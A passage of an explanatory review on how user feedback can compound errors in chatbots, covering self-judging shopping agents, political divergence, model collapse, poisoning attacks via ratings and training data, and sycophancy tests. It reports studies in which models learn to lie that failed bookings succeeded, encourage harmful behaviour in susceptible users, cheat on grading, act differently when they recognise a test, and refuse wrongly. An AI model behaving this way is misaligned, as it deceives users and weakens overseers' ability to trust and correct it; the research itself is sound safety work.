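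Kongsilp then made the users more realistic, so some were polite about failures. One user wanted a pair of loafers, and the model bought nothing. The user thanked it warmly for trying and left, and a second version of the judge gave the attempt the top score. Three of the five lives with this judge learned from one to three such failures on the first night. By the next morning their scores had fallen to between 0 and 3, and they never recovered. From then on almost every attempt failed, so almost everything they learned from was a failure too. The other two lives ended at 55 and 57.

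A third version of the judge first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict. On recorded reactions, it misclassified 1.0% of give-ups and polite complaints as successes, compared with 15.8% for the second version. Four of its five lives scored between 53 and 60 on day 14. The fifth learned from a single polite give-up on the first night and fell to zero.

But the scores of the four healthy lives then fell to between 36 and 44 on day 30 and between 9 and 22 on day 60, when the lives that learned from the true outcome still averaged 62. Failed attempts can't easily explain the decline, because they made up no more than 10% of what these four lives learned from. The strict judge accepted only about two attempts a day, compared with about 20 with the true outcome, so the model may have had too little to learn from. Yet some lives with the first judge had kept their gains for two weeks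 with even fewer accepted attempts. Kongsilp leaves the cause open and suggests limiting a model to two true successes a day to see whether its scores fall in the same way.

Across 97 of the shopping lives, models that learned from more failures in the first two weeks tended to score lower on day 14 (a correlation of −0.81). That correlation is partly circular, since a model that has already collapsed produces only failures. The first night is a fairer test because all the lives started at about the same level. Of the 20 lives with a separate judge, seven learned from a failure that night, and six of those ended between 0 and 3. Of the other 13, only one ended below 28, and it had never learned anything.

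The shop makes these collapses look more alarming than they are. Before training, the model bought something in only 19% of the exam tasks. After two weeks of learning from the true outcome, it bought something in 99%, but its purchases were no better than before. The models therefore mostly learned to finish a purchase, and those that collapsed stopped buying. A large chatbot is unlikely to lose broad knowledge as easily as this small model lost one simple routine.

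The experiments have other weaknesses. Kongsilp designed the simulated shoppers, and the guide for training the third judge contained an example almost identical to the failure that caused the earlier collapses. The self-judging models could also retry failed tasks and learn from the second attempt, unlike the models that learned from the true outcome, so the judge wasn't the only difference between them.

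### Customers who couldn't see the mistake

Users in the shop always knew whether they had got what they wanted. The last experiment used τ²-bench, a customer-service test in which an agent changes bookings, orders and phone plans in a database that the customer can't see. Kongsilp ran models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters for 30 days each, with three lives for each arrangement. Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, simulated the customers.

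The judge read the customers' reactions correctly, but the customers were often wrong about whether the agent had succeeded. One customer asked the agent to cancel all their flights. The agent failed, but the customer said everything was perfect, so the conversation became a training example. Failures like this one made up 80% of the training examples. The larger model's success rate on the test fell from 23% to 4%.

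The larger model also got worse when it learned from the true outcome, falling from 23% to 13%, so bad feedback may not explain the whole fall. With three lives each, the gap between 4% and 13% could be chance. The difference was much clearer on airline tasks, which both groups had practised. The models that learned from the true outcome ended at 35%, compared with 2% for those that learned from customers.

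The decline with perfect feedback suggests a different risk, which is that training a model only on its own successes may make it narrower, even when every lesson is right. Nearly three quarters of the correct lessons were about airlines, where the model succeeded most often. Its airline score rose from 28% to 35%, but its score on phone problems, which it never practised, fell from 32% to 10%. The smaller model did slightly better after learning from customers (15%) than from true outcomes (13%), probably because it learned from few conversations and so changed little.

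### Opposed audiences

Companies don't all have the same users, so the same training method could make their chatbots diverge. Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* by training two copies of the same model on feedback from two audiences, one with 90% Democrats and 10% Republicans and the other with the reverse.

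For each of 500 survey questions, the model wrote eight answers, and 50 simulated users each preferred the answer most popular in their own party. The researchers then compared the two copies on 160 questions that neither had been trained on, chosen because Democrats and Republicans disagree about them most.

| Model | Unseen questions on which the two copies chose different answers |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 40.9% |
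| Mistral, 7 billion | 12.1% |
| GPT-OSS, 20 billion | 20.6% |

These are averages over five runs for each model. Some of the difference may be random, because the researchers never trained two copies on the same audience to see how far they would diverge by chance. But in all 15 runs, the copy with mostly Democratic users gave answers that were more popular with Democrats on average. For Qwen, the effect carried over to whole subjects left out of training, such as foreign policy. It was weaker and less consistent in the other two models.

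This divergence shows that a model can learn its audience's leanings and apply them to questions the audience never rated. It isn't an error in itself, because opinion questions have no right answer.

A 90/10 audience is a stress test because real audiences are much more mixed. In a companion experiment with 1,884 Americans, Democrats' and Republicans' model choices differed by about 10 percentage points at first, and by about 20 in a later task that paid them for accuracy. With two equal-sized parties and only two models, a 20-point gap would give each model a 60/40 audience, while a 90/10 audience would require an 80-point gap. The simulated users also never disagreed with their own party, which made the feedback even more one-sided. The amount of training mattered too, and a gentler version made the copies differ on only 3% to 4% of the questions.

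The researchers also mixed the audiences. As they drew more of the feedback from the whole population, the share of questions on which the copies differed fell from 31.9% to 3.8%. The effect is large, but it comes from a single run per condition on a model with only 0.5 billion parameters. Pooling feedback would be harder in practice, because competing companies would have to share it or agree on a common standard.

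Errors would compound here only if users noticed that the models had diverged and switched to the one that suited them better, making the next round of feedback more one-sided. Törnberg and colleagues only simulated this loop. In the companion experiment, politics affected which existing chatbot people chose, but nobody has tested whether people would choose between models based on the differences that the training produced.

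In the simulation, 5,000 users choose among four models over 100 rounds. Each model has a position *z* on a scale from left (−1) to right (1) and moves according to

$$z_{t+1} = z_t + \eta\,(\bar f_t - z_t) - \lambda z_t$$

where *f̄_t* is the average feedback from the model's own users, *η* is how strongly the model responds to it, and *λ* is a pull back towards the centre. Suppose that for every step a model takes to one side, its average user shifts by *s* steps. Near the centre, the carry-over *g* is then 1 + *η*(*s* − 1) − *λ*. With the main settings (*η* = 0.05 and *λ* = 0.01), small differences grow only if *s* is above 1.2, so the audience has to move further than the model did. When the researchers shuffled the feedback among the models, which sets *s* to zero, the differences almost disappeared.

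The main simulation assumes that users are very sensitive to a model's politics. At the levels of sensitivity that the human experiment supports, the models drift apart in some cases but not others.

### Training on generated text

People often confuse these loops with model collapse, which does not require user ratings. In model collapse, a model gets worse because it learns from text or images that earlier models generated. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) attributes this mainly to a gradual loss of information about the original data. Rare facts and unusual phrasings can drop out of one model's output, so they are missing from the next model's training data.

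*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) argues that the danger is much smaller if developers keep the original data. In its experiments, collapse no longer occurred when generated material was added to the real data instead of replacing it. Adding data is closer to normal practice than the experiments in which each model learned only from the one before, because developers have little reason to throw their original data away.

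The reply doesn't fully settle the matter. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites a later theoretical result in which collapse persists even when real data is mixed with generated data, and suggests that each round may need fresh real data. In Hardt's analysis, if half of each round's training data is fresh and the rest comes from the latest model, the original error falls to a tenth within four rounds. If the developer instead keeps all the old generated text and adds equal amounts of fresh and generated data, the same improvement takes on the order of a hundred rounds. However, Hardt assumes unlimited data, so the analysis leaves out the random losses that make rare material disappear.

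User feedback enters the retraining process when people choose which outputs to keep. Image generators, for example, often offer several versions of a picture, and users post the one they like best. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (2024) proves that retraining on the chosen outputs works like training for a reward, even if nobody has built a reward model.

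Suppose a chatbot gives an agreeable wrong answer 30% of the time. It offers users two answers at a time, and when one is right and the other wrong, they pick the wrong one 55% of the time. If the developer retrains only on the answers users pick, the wrong answer's share passes 50% after nine rounds and 90% after about thirty. If half the training data in every round is instead original text in which the wrong answer appears 30% of the time, its share settles at about 32%. In this example, the original data protects against the users' bias as well as collapse.

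In the newest theoretical work, *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026), a model's outputs also influence what users like, and their new preferences then decide what the next model learns from. This extends an old concern about recommender systems, that they change users' tastes, to the training of the model itself. Such changes would also make compounding harder to detect, because users who had grown used to flattery would not report it as a fault.

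### Evidence from commercial chatbots

Showing that errors compound requires evidence from several versions of the same chatbot. The sycophantic GPT‑4o of April 2025 doesn't provide it, because OpenAI's account covers a single update. Cursor's Composer would be a good test because it gets a new version as often as every five hours, so ten rounds could take about two days. But Cursor hasn't published results from a long series of versions.

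Nie and colleagues report that seven of the eight versions of Meta's social-app characters released after the public launch increased engagement. The exception was version 12. On users' conversations, the reward model scored its answers higher than the previous version's 70.7% of the time, which was unusually high. On conversations from Meta's internal testing, it did so only 43.7% of the time. Version 12 had been fitted too closely to the reward model, and users who chatted with the characters did so 2.9% less. The team now aims to keep the rate on users' conversations below 65%, and the next three versions increased engagement.

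Other faults also rose and then fell. Emoji use jumped in versions 11 and 12 before falling. In internal tests, wrongful refusals rose above 30% in versions 5 and 6 but were down to about 20% by version 15. Staff made the corrections, although Nie and colleagues describe the process as self-correcting. Staff tracked a dozen such measures, and after version 12 they changed the annotators' guidelines and the training data to reduce the emojis.

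Meta's training method probably helped as well. Each round appears to start from the same general-purpose Llama model, so a bad version can affect the next one through the data but not through its weights. Annotators also supply new judgments in every round, which proved necessary. A reward model trained on data up to September 2024 predicted annotators' later choices in live chats no better than chance. Retraining it on each new batch raised its accuracy on that batch to 63–67%.

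This is good evidence that repeated rounds don't have to make a chatbot worse, but it isn't a clean test of learning from users, because annotators supplied the main reward. Meta kept users' reactions out of reinforcement learning because it expected the model to exploit the biases in them. Engagement also doesn't measure whether the answers were right. Version 7 scored 50.5% on a maths test, compared with 68.0% for the Llama model of the same size. Most test scores had held steady or risen since version 2, so this looks like a one-off loss from specialising rather than one that built up over time.

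One of Meta's experiments shows how a chatbot's habit might pass from version to version without being rewarded. The engineers removed all emojis from the reward model's input, so emojis could no longer affect the reward. The average number of emojis per answer still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 during training. The chatbot was copying the style of earlier messages in its training conversations, and previous versions of the chatbot wrote many of those messages.

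The clearest case of compounding in a commercial chatbot is the spread of goblins through ChatGPT's metaphors. OpenAI explains that the reward for the Nerdy personality made goblins more common, and that some of the model's answers then became examples for further training, which strengthened the habit. Users and staff noticed an increase with GPT‑5.1 and a larger one with GPT‑5.4. GPT‑5.5 never had the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins even more often than GPT‑5.4, and OpenAI found many examples of both words in GPT‑5.5's training data.

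OpenAI removed the reward that caused this habit and filtered mentions of the creatures out of its training data. GPT‑5.5 was already in training by then, so the company had to add an instruction in Codex to suppress mentions of goblins. User ratings didn't cause the habit, but the same thing could happen with a fault that users reward if their favourite answers become training examples for the next model.

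## Can a small group of users change a chatbot for everyone?

A chatbot can learn bad behavior from a small minority of its users. Some users want it to misbehave and may rate its answers dishonestly. Others mean no harm but are easily pleased, so they give high ratings to answers that are bad for them. If the company trains on either group's ratings, every user gets the resulting model. The easily pleased users are harder to deal with, because their ratings are sincere and the company has no reason to ban them.

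### Tay

The best-known chatbot targeted by hostile users is Tay, which Microsoft put on Twitter on 23 March 2016. Tay was supposed to learn more about language the more people chatted with it (Vanian, 2016, *Microsoft Says It’s Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot*). It soon began to post racist messages and deny the Holocaust, and Microsoft deactivated it within 24 hours (BBC, *Tay*). Peter Lee, Microsoft's head of research, blamed a coordinated attack by "a subset of people" and admitted the company had overlooked this kind of abuse.

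Lee didn't explain how the attack worked. PCWorld wrote that many people believed Tay learned the phrases users told it to repeat. Some of Tay's offensive posts were answers to questions rather than repetitions, but that doesn't prove it had learned them from its attackers.

Tay is weak evidence about today's chatbots, because an abusive user can now affect other people only if the company trains on the conversation and releases the resulting model. Tay's attackers also didn't use ratings. The episode does show that people will try to corrupt a chatbot within hours of its launch, and that a company can prepare for abuse and still fail to anticipate the kind that occurs.

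### Separating helpers from trolls

Meta expected hostile users when it publicly released BlenderBot 3, the research chatbot that later improved with feedback. In *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022) compared ways to separate "helpers" from "trolls". They used 200 labelled examples to train a small model to recognise offensive messages. Crowdworkers had written the messages, but the researchers simulated the users. Each simulated user supplied about ten messages, and the researchers changed some labels to imitate trolls.

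The model's error rate was 4% when all the users were helpers, and it rose to 31% when half were trolls who mislabelled 80% of their messages.

Most of the filters trained a model on part of the data and used it to predict the other labels. A label was suspicious if it differed from the prediction. The filters then removed the suspicious labels, every user who had too many of them, or both.

| Behaviour of the trolls (half of all users) | No filter | Drop suspicious labels | Drop suspicious users | Do both | Perfect filter |
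|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give the wrong label 80% of the time | 31% | 19% | 23% | 12% | 8% |
| Label most messages at random | 16% | 8% | 13% | 8% | 6% |
| Call every message safe | 21% | 20% | 20% | 10% | 6% |
| Send only subtle abuse and call it safe | 21% | 31% | 38% | 28% | 5% |

Doing both usually worked best, because trolls tend to troll repeatedly but also label some messages correctly. It also threw away a lot of good data. Against the trolls in the first row, it caught 83% of the trolling, but nearly half of what it removed was not trolling. Against those in the last row, all three filters did worse than no filter. Ju and colleagues suspect this was partly because the data contained no correctly labelled examples of subtle abuse.

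A company would normally expect far fewer than half of its users to be trolls. In a separate test without filters, the error rate rose steadily with the share of wrong labels, reaching about 50% when half the labels were wrong. If 5% of users were trolls who mislabelled 80% of their messages, only 4% of the labels would be wrong, so the damage should be small. Filtering might then add about as many errors as it prevents, since the three filters in the table raised the error rate from 4% to between 5% and 6% when there were no trolls.

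Ju and colleagues also tested the filter on 527 messages from BlenderBot 3's real users. Crowdworkers had judged 31% of the users' messages in this data to be poor, and 42% of those (about 13% of all messages) to be rude or inappropriate. The filter found bad messages more accurately when it also considered what else the same person had written. But this test was about offensive messages, and a user who writes politely can still give dishonest ratings.

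### Planting a false claim

A careful attacker could concentrate their effort on one claim, unlike trolls who mislabel everything they see. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested whether a single user could plant false information this way. Their simulated attacker could write prompts and rate answers, as any user can, but had no access to the training system.

The researchers mixed 200 of the attacker's ratings with 1,800 ordinary ones and trained Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model, directly on the mixture. When asked to choose between a true statement and a false one, the model chose a false claim about an invented animal up to 65% of the time, compared with 5% before. For false financial news, the figure rose from 34% to about 81%. The model's score on a short test of general knowledge barely changed, so a company that checked only that score would have missed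 the problem.

The attack was much weaker when the model had to answer in its own words. The model usually went back to its original answers about the animal and the news, even in runs where the attacker supplied 40% of the ratings. In a preliminary run with 5,000 dishonest ratings out of 10,000, it gave false answers only 16% of the time. An insecure coding habit was easier to plant and appeared in 60% of the programs the model wrote. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to make a model do more of something it already does than to teach it a new claim.

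The paper describes a second training method as giving comparable results, but reports much lower figures for it, at 11% for multiple choice and 5% for open answers.

The experiment also left out most of the steps between a user's rating and the training of a commercial model. Every dishonest rating went straight into training, and the attacker supplied a tenth of the data. For its AI characters, Meta removes near-duplicate conversations and has annotators judge the rest, so an attacker would have to get past both. Hillel and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't test the safeguards of commercial systems.

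Their most worrying result is that the model still chose the false news 73% of the time when 100 dishonest ratings were mixed with 10,000 ordinary ones. Hillel and colleagues conclude that the number of dishonest ratings matters more than their share. One likely reason is that the ordinary ratings came from a general collection and had little to do with the planted claim, so they did little to contradict it.

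Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found the same pattern in pre-training. About 250 malicious documents were enough to make a model produce gibberish whenever its prompt contained a certain phrase. This worked on models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. But the researchers wrote those documents, whereas a user can only rate what the chatbot writes. In a related experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect.

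### When clean data strengthens the poison

Adding clean data can even make poisoned data more effective. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) trained small models on poisoned examples that all shared an identifying feature, such as a user's name. In one experiment with a harmless behavior, the examples answered requests for a bird with names from an 1838 book that are no longer used. After training on 600 of these examples without any clean data, Qwen3-8B answered general questions in a 19th-century manner 8.1% of the time when the user's name was present. When the researchers added 20,000 clean examples with other users' names and current bird names, the figure rose to 71.9%, but the behavior stayed rare when the original user's name was absent.

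Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple statistical model. If every example has both the task and the feature, training can't tell which of them goes with the odd behaviour, and it mostly settles on the task. Clean examples of the same task show that the feature makes the difference. In their model, the share of the odd behaviour that appears when the feature is present is

$$L = \frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{c}{n_p} + \dfrac{c}{a + q\,n_c}}$$

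where *n_p* and *n_c* are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and *q* runs from 0 to 1 according to how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones. The constants *a* and *c* measure how strongly training resists linking the behaviour to the task and to the feature. Clarke and colleagues use *a* = 50 and *c* = 1,500 as an illustration. With 5,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones, *L* is about 3%. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises it to 76%, but adding 100,000 unrelated ones leaves it at 3%.

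The effect can also involve harmful behaviour. In another experiment, the poisoned examples showed a model following instructions to cheat on how its work was graded. Before training, 4.3% of answers given under the same instructions were harmful. This rose to 6.7% after training on the poisoned examples alone, and to 15.7% when clean examples made up 80% of the data.

These examples were not user ratings, and the researchers chose both the poison and the clean data to go with it. A company's data would contain many ordinary conversations of the same kind as an attacker's, but nobody has tested whether those ordinary conversations would strengthen dishonest ratings in this way. Still, the finding means that a company can't be sure a suspicious batch of data is harmless, even if a model trained on that batch alone behaves well.

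### The 2% who were easily pleased

Feedback can be just as harmful when nobody is attacking. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained the small model Llama 3 8B on ratings from simulated users. They used four settings:

- **Therapy.** Users described a problem, such as a temptation to use drugs, and liked being encouraged. The model learned to encourage them.
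- **Booking.** The model tried to book a trip, but the booking system failed without the user seeing it. The model learned to claim success or to talk the user out of the trip.
- **Advice.** Users asked whether to try something harmful for the first time. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks.
- **Politics.** Users asked questions that revealed their opinions. The model learned to agree strongly, even with extreme ones.

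At first, every user rewarded this behaviour, which isn't realistic. The researchers repeated the therapy experiment with a mixture of users and reduced the share of susceptible ones to 2%. The model still learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users, while giving the other 98% appropriate advice. It identified the susceptible users from background notes that described them as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The result also held when the notes didn't call them gullible.

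A simple calculation shows why such a small share can be enough. Suppose that validating a user's bad idea raises the rating by 3 points if the user is easily pleased and lowers it by 1 point otherwise. If *s* is the share of easily pleased users, a model that can't tell users apart changes its average rating by

$$3s - (1 - s) = 4s - 1$$

when it validates everyone. That pays only if *s* is above 25%, and at 2% it loses 0.92 points. But a model that can recognise the easily pleased users gains 3 points with each of them and loses nothing with the rest. A smaller share gives it fewer chances to learn the difference, but doesn't remove the reward for learning it.

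User feedback is riskier than annotator feedback partly because the model can have more information about the person judging it. Williams and colleagues point out that a model usually has no information about an annotator, but can learn a lot about a user from the conversation. Features such as memory provide even more information.

The researchers tried two remedies. Mixing in standard safety data did little to reduce the harm in the therapy setting, even when it made up as much as 75% of the training data. Using GPT‑4o-mini to remove conversations with harmful answers often helped, but no version of this filter worked best in every setting. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the chatbot from lying that bookings had succeeded, but the chatbot learned to steer users away from booking, which is harder to spot.

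Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language mostly missed the change. When 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model's scores were no different from the original's. This was to be expected, since the test questions didn't come from people who looked susceptible, and the model behaved well with everyone else. Safety data made the scores more misleading by improving them without removing the harmful behaviour. AI judges shown the model's answers to the training users could recognise the blatant cases in therapy and politics, but they often missed the subtler manipulation in the other two settings.

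These results all depend on how the simulated users reacted, and the researchers told those users what to like. But real people do sometimes reward harmful answers. In the study of rated Claude conversations, people who appeared to have adopted a false belief gave more thumbs-up than average.

### Later tests

Three later studies used similar simulations, and their results are more mixed.

In *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 20,000 therapy conversations and varied the share of users with harmful wishes. When trained to imitate the best-rated conversations, the model scored 27.9% on a deception test if no users had harmful wishes, 30.5% if 10% did, 28.8% if 20% did, and 36.5% if all did. The overall trend is plausible, but the effect at 10% is too small and uneven to support a strong conclusion.

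Williams and colleagues had trained only a few models, none with more than 27 billion parameters, so it was unclear whether larger models would exploit users less. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) trained 11 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters in three of the same settings, with half the users susceptible. Larger models exploited susceptible users less in the therapy setting (a rank correlation of −0.84 with size) but more in the advice and politics settings (+0.81 and +0.72).

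The difference seems to depend on how the model recognises a susceptible user. In the therapy setting, the prompts gave the model the role of therapist and described the user as vulnerable, and larger models responded with more caution. In the advice setting, the only clue was that some users wrote as if they wanted approval, and larger models were better at detecting and exploiting this. When the researchers added the therapist role and user descriptions to the advice setting and removed the differences in writing style, the results moved close to those in the therapy setting.

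Larger size alone did not protect users. Two 7-billion-parameter models without safety training exploited users in the therapy setting about as much as the smallest chatbots did. Eshuijs and colleagues also examined seven safety tests, most of which did not predict which models would become harmful. A sycophancy test predicted this in the advice setting but not in the therapy setting.

Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, asked what happens when the model can't see which users want validation. They used a published system that trains empathetic chatbots on simulated users' emotional reactions. By default, just under a quarter of those users (24.6%) secretly hope the chatbot will tell them they weren't to blame. They varied this share from 0% to 50% and tested the trained models on 1,000 Reddit posts in which people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were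 at fault. Reddit users had already voted on that question for each post.

Before training, the model told 34% of the people who were at fault that they weren't. Training without validation-seekers left this figure almost unchanged, but each 10-percentage-point increase in their share raised it by 3 to 4 points. The model could still distinguish people who were at fault from those who weren't about as well as before, but it became more likely to tell anyone that they weren't at fault. Asking the model to say if they were wrong didn't help people at fault much. The figure rose by 11 points for those who asked and by 13 points for those who didn't.

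When its training included information about what each user wanted, the model mostly behaved as Williams and colleagues had found. It sided with nearly all the validation-seekers, whether or not they were at fault, and became stricter with the others. If a chatbot can recognise easily pleased users, they therefore receive most of the harm themselves. Otherwise, they can make it more flattering to everyone, an effect that standard tests of sycophancy and empathy mostly failed to detect too.

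Zhang and colleagues also checked publicly released models that other teams had trained for empathy. Five of the six usable models sided more often than their base models with people who were at fault and had asked for honesty. These models differ in other ways too, so the mix of users may not be the reason.

### Dilution, filters and the lack of a public case

A large pool of ratings can outweigh a few bad ones when many honest users rate the same thing. Suppose 80% of honest users choose the correct answer over a false one, and attackers always choose the false one. If 1,000 honest users vote, the attackers need 601 votes to win. If only 20 honest users vote, the attackers need 13. Obscure questions are therefore much easier to attack than popular ones, however many ratings the company collects on other subjects.

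The experiments broadly fit this. Scattered trolling does little harm when trolls are rare, but 100 ratings aimed at one claim had an effect even when mixed with 10,000 unrelated ones. However, Clarke and colleagues cite an earlier study in which attackers who controlled less than about 5% of the preference data failed to create a backdoor (a hidden behaviour set off by a particular cue) that worked on every kind of request. Nobody has tested how many honest ratings on the same subject it would take to cancel a planted claim.

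Dilution offers less protection against easily pleased users. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, a smaller share of these users caused a smaller shift. But feedback from the other users seldom counteracted it, because the model rarely tried challenging them and so rarely learned that they might have preferred being challenged. In Williams and colleagues' experiment, the other 98% of users couldn't correct the model's behaviour because they never saw it.

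Another reply is that providers filter out suspicious accounts. Ju and colleagues' results support this, since looking at everything a user had done usually caught more trolling than looking at each label separately. Meta did something similar when it discarded praise from people who had tried to provoke BlenderBot 3. But Ju and colleagues also found that a filter can fail against one kind of troll while working well against others, and these studies did not test how well commercial filters work against a patient attacker. Account filters also do nothing about easily pleased users, who are ordinary customers and do not behave suspiciously.

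No major chatbot is publicly known to have been poisoned through its ratings. Neither Hillel and colleagues nor Williams and colleagues describe a case, though one would have strengthened their argument. This is some evidence that such attacks are rare or usually fail, especially obvious ones like the attack on Tay, which the public noticed within hours. It is weaker evidence about attacks that plant a false claim on an obscure subject, which few people would ask about, or that make a chatbot flatter people who enjoy it and have no reason to complain.

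## What does monitoring catch, and what does it miss?

Standard tests mostly missed the harm in the experiments with easily pleased users, but other checks might have found it. A company can screen the feedback before training on it, test the new model on fixed questions, check its behaviour, let experts try it, compare it with the old version among real users, release it gradually, and withdraw it if something goes wrong. These checks catch different faults, but several work only if users notice a fault and dislike it.

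### Screening and fixed tests

Screening can remove duplicate ratings, spam and accounts that rate dishonestly, but not a bias that honest users share. To find such a bias, a company could send a random sample of rated answers to experts who haven't seen the ratings. If users liked right and wrong answers equally often, the ratings contain no information about accuracy.

Fixed capability tests, such as exam questions with known answers, catch only the faults their questions cover. The GPT‑4o update that led the model to flatter users passed these tests because none of the questions checked for flattery.

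The tests can also be misleading. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety and testing document released with the model, reports scores on HealthBench, which grades answers to health questions against a list of criteria. Longer answers have more chances to meet a criterion, so OpenAI adjusts the scores for length. On the version for clinicians, the adjustment lowers GPT‑5.5's score from 57.2 to 51.8 and GPT‑6 Astra's from 68.2 to 64.7. Without it, a company could mistake a wordier model for a better one. OpenAI also revised Astra's HealthBench scores 19 days after publication because it had misconfigured the test.

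High test scores don't guarantee that people will find a model reliable. GPT‑6.2 Astra came second on a widely used index of tests in November 2026, but the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (*跑分狂飙，实测翻车，刚发的GPT-6.2暴露了OpenAI的软肋*, 2026) reported that developers immediately complained that it was unstable and communicated poorly. The tests may not have covered what bothered these developers, though the complaints were first impressions from a few prominent users and don't show that the tests were wrong.

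### How many questions a test needs

Suppose an update lowers a chatbot's true accuracy from 84% to 80%. By the usual standard, a test should have an 80% chance of detecting the fall (its power) and only a 5% chance of reporting a difference when nothing has changed. The number of questions needed for each version is

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

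where *p₁* and *p₂* are the two accuracies, 1.96 comes from the 5% level and 0.84 from the 80% power. Here that is 7.84 × 0.2944 / 0.0016, or about 1,440 questions.

| True change in accuracy | Questions needed per version |
|---|---|
| 84% to 76% | 390 |
| 84% to 80% | 1,440 |
| 84% to 82% | 5,530 |
| 84% to 83% | 21,600 |

Detecting a fall half as large takes roughly four times as many questions. With only 100 questions per version, a company would detect the fall to 80% about one time in nine.

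The formula assumes that each version gets different questions. Giving both versions the same questions is more efficient, because the company can then look only at the answers that changed. If the update breaks 8% of the answers and fixes 4%, about 590 questions are enough to detect the net fall of four points. But a test with 1,440 questions across 20 subjects has only 72 per subject, far too few to detect a fall of that size in a single subject.

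### Testing how a chatbot behaves

A behaviour test checks what a chatbot does by default, such as whether it praises a bad plan or drops a correct answer when the user objects. It can catch faults that users enjoy, because users don't do the grading, but only if somebody has thought to test for them.

OpenAI tests new models on conversations in which users of earlier models had flagged a factual error, and measures both whether the new model makes any error and whether it repeats the flagged one. OpenAI found that GPT‑6 Astra made substantially fewer errors than the earlier GPT‑5.6 Sol. This is a safer use of feedback than training on it, since the complaints only determine which questions are tested. However, the test can't include errors that no user noticed.

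Many sycophancy tests stop after one exchange, and a fault may take longer to appear. Jittham (2026), in *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models*, asked six models from 2024 and 2025 whether 200 hotel reviews were genuine, then contradicted every answer. Average accuracy fell from 60.4% to 54.2%. Asking "Are you sure?" changed between 4% and 11% of the answers. The size of the effect is uncertain because the models changed from right to wrong in 19.4% of cases and from wrong to right in 6.1%, which would normally mean a fall of 13 points rather than 6.

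Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. In Anthropic's automated audit of Claude Mythos 5.2, 43% of transcripts showed internal signs that the model was treating the situation as a test and letting this affect a choice, up from 36% for an earlier model. Cheema (2026) points out this increase in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, and criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how much such awareness changes the model's behaviour. Anthropic reports that the effects have so far been modest for another model, Claude Sonnet 5.

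Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models*, criticise these tests for a different reason. Sycophancy means trying to please someone, but none of the studies they reviewed measured how people perceive the answers. Researchers instead add a made-up user profile, ask "Are you sure?", insert misleading words or images, or have another model grade the answers. Batzner and colleagues argue that tests that don't involve people should use a narrower term, such as "agreeableness bias".

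The criticism matters most for praise and tone, where one person may find an answer warm and another may find it fawning. It matters less for factual errors, such as when a chatbot agrees that a dangerous combination of medicines is safe. That answer is harmful whether or not the user finds it flattering, and a user who enjoys flattery may not recognise the danger.

*User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) provides some of the missing evidence on how users perceive sycophancy. The researchers collected 3,600 Reddit posts and about 140,000 comments from the second half of 2025. Many people found chatbots' praise irritating or worried that it encouraged bad decisions, but some who were isolated or dealing with trauma sought out affirming answers. A single score for agreement can't show whether comfort helps someone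 or keeps them from getting help. Because the researchers searched for posts about flattery, their data can't show how common either view is.

### When less flattery means fewer corrections

A company that trains against a sycophancy score can overcorrect. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, August 2026) showed that training a model to resist pressure can also make it reject valid corrections.

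The test covered four small open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters. If a model's first answer was right, the simulated user suggested a wrong one and asked if the model was sure. If the first answer was wrong, the user supplied evidence for the right one. A reliable model should keep its answer in the first case and change it in the second.

Before any extra training, three of the four models abandoned a correct answer 50% to 74% of the time on average, while Qwen3 did so 17% of the time. All four accepted a correction 54% to 64% of the time when it came as a reference note, but 40% to 56% of the time when the user presented the same note as their own opinion. Chatbots may therefore be less likely to accept a correction that users give in their own words than the same information in a document.

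The researchers then trained the models to keep correct answers under pressure. On a fact-checking task, this made Llama 3.1 give in 33 percentage points less often, but it also accepted corrections 49 to 54 points less often. On questions about obscure people and things, the same model gave in 42 points less often and accepted corrections about 10 points more often, so the trade-off isn't inevitable.

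Training for both goals together helped, but it failed to improve both in 7 of the 16 combinations of model and task. Qwen3, which had resisted pressure best at the start, did worst. Ma and colleagues found that many of the same internal components drive both behaviours, which may explain why changing one disturbs the other. Larger models may separate the two better, but a test that measures only resistance can't show this, because a model that never changes its mind would get a perfect score.

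Over-correction can also affect tone. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 was much less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6 but gave slightly more "wet blanket" answers, which are needlessly discouraging, dismissive or moralising. Anthropic caught this side effect because it measured both faults.

### Experts, A/B tests and rollback

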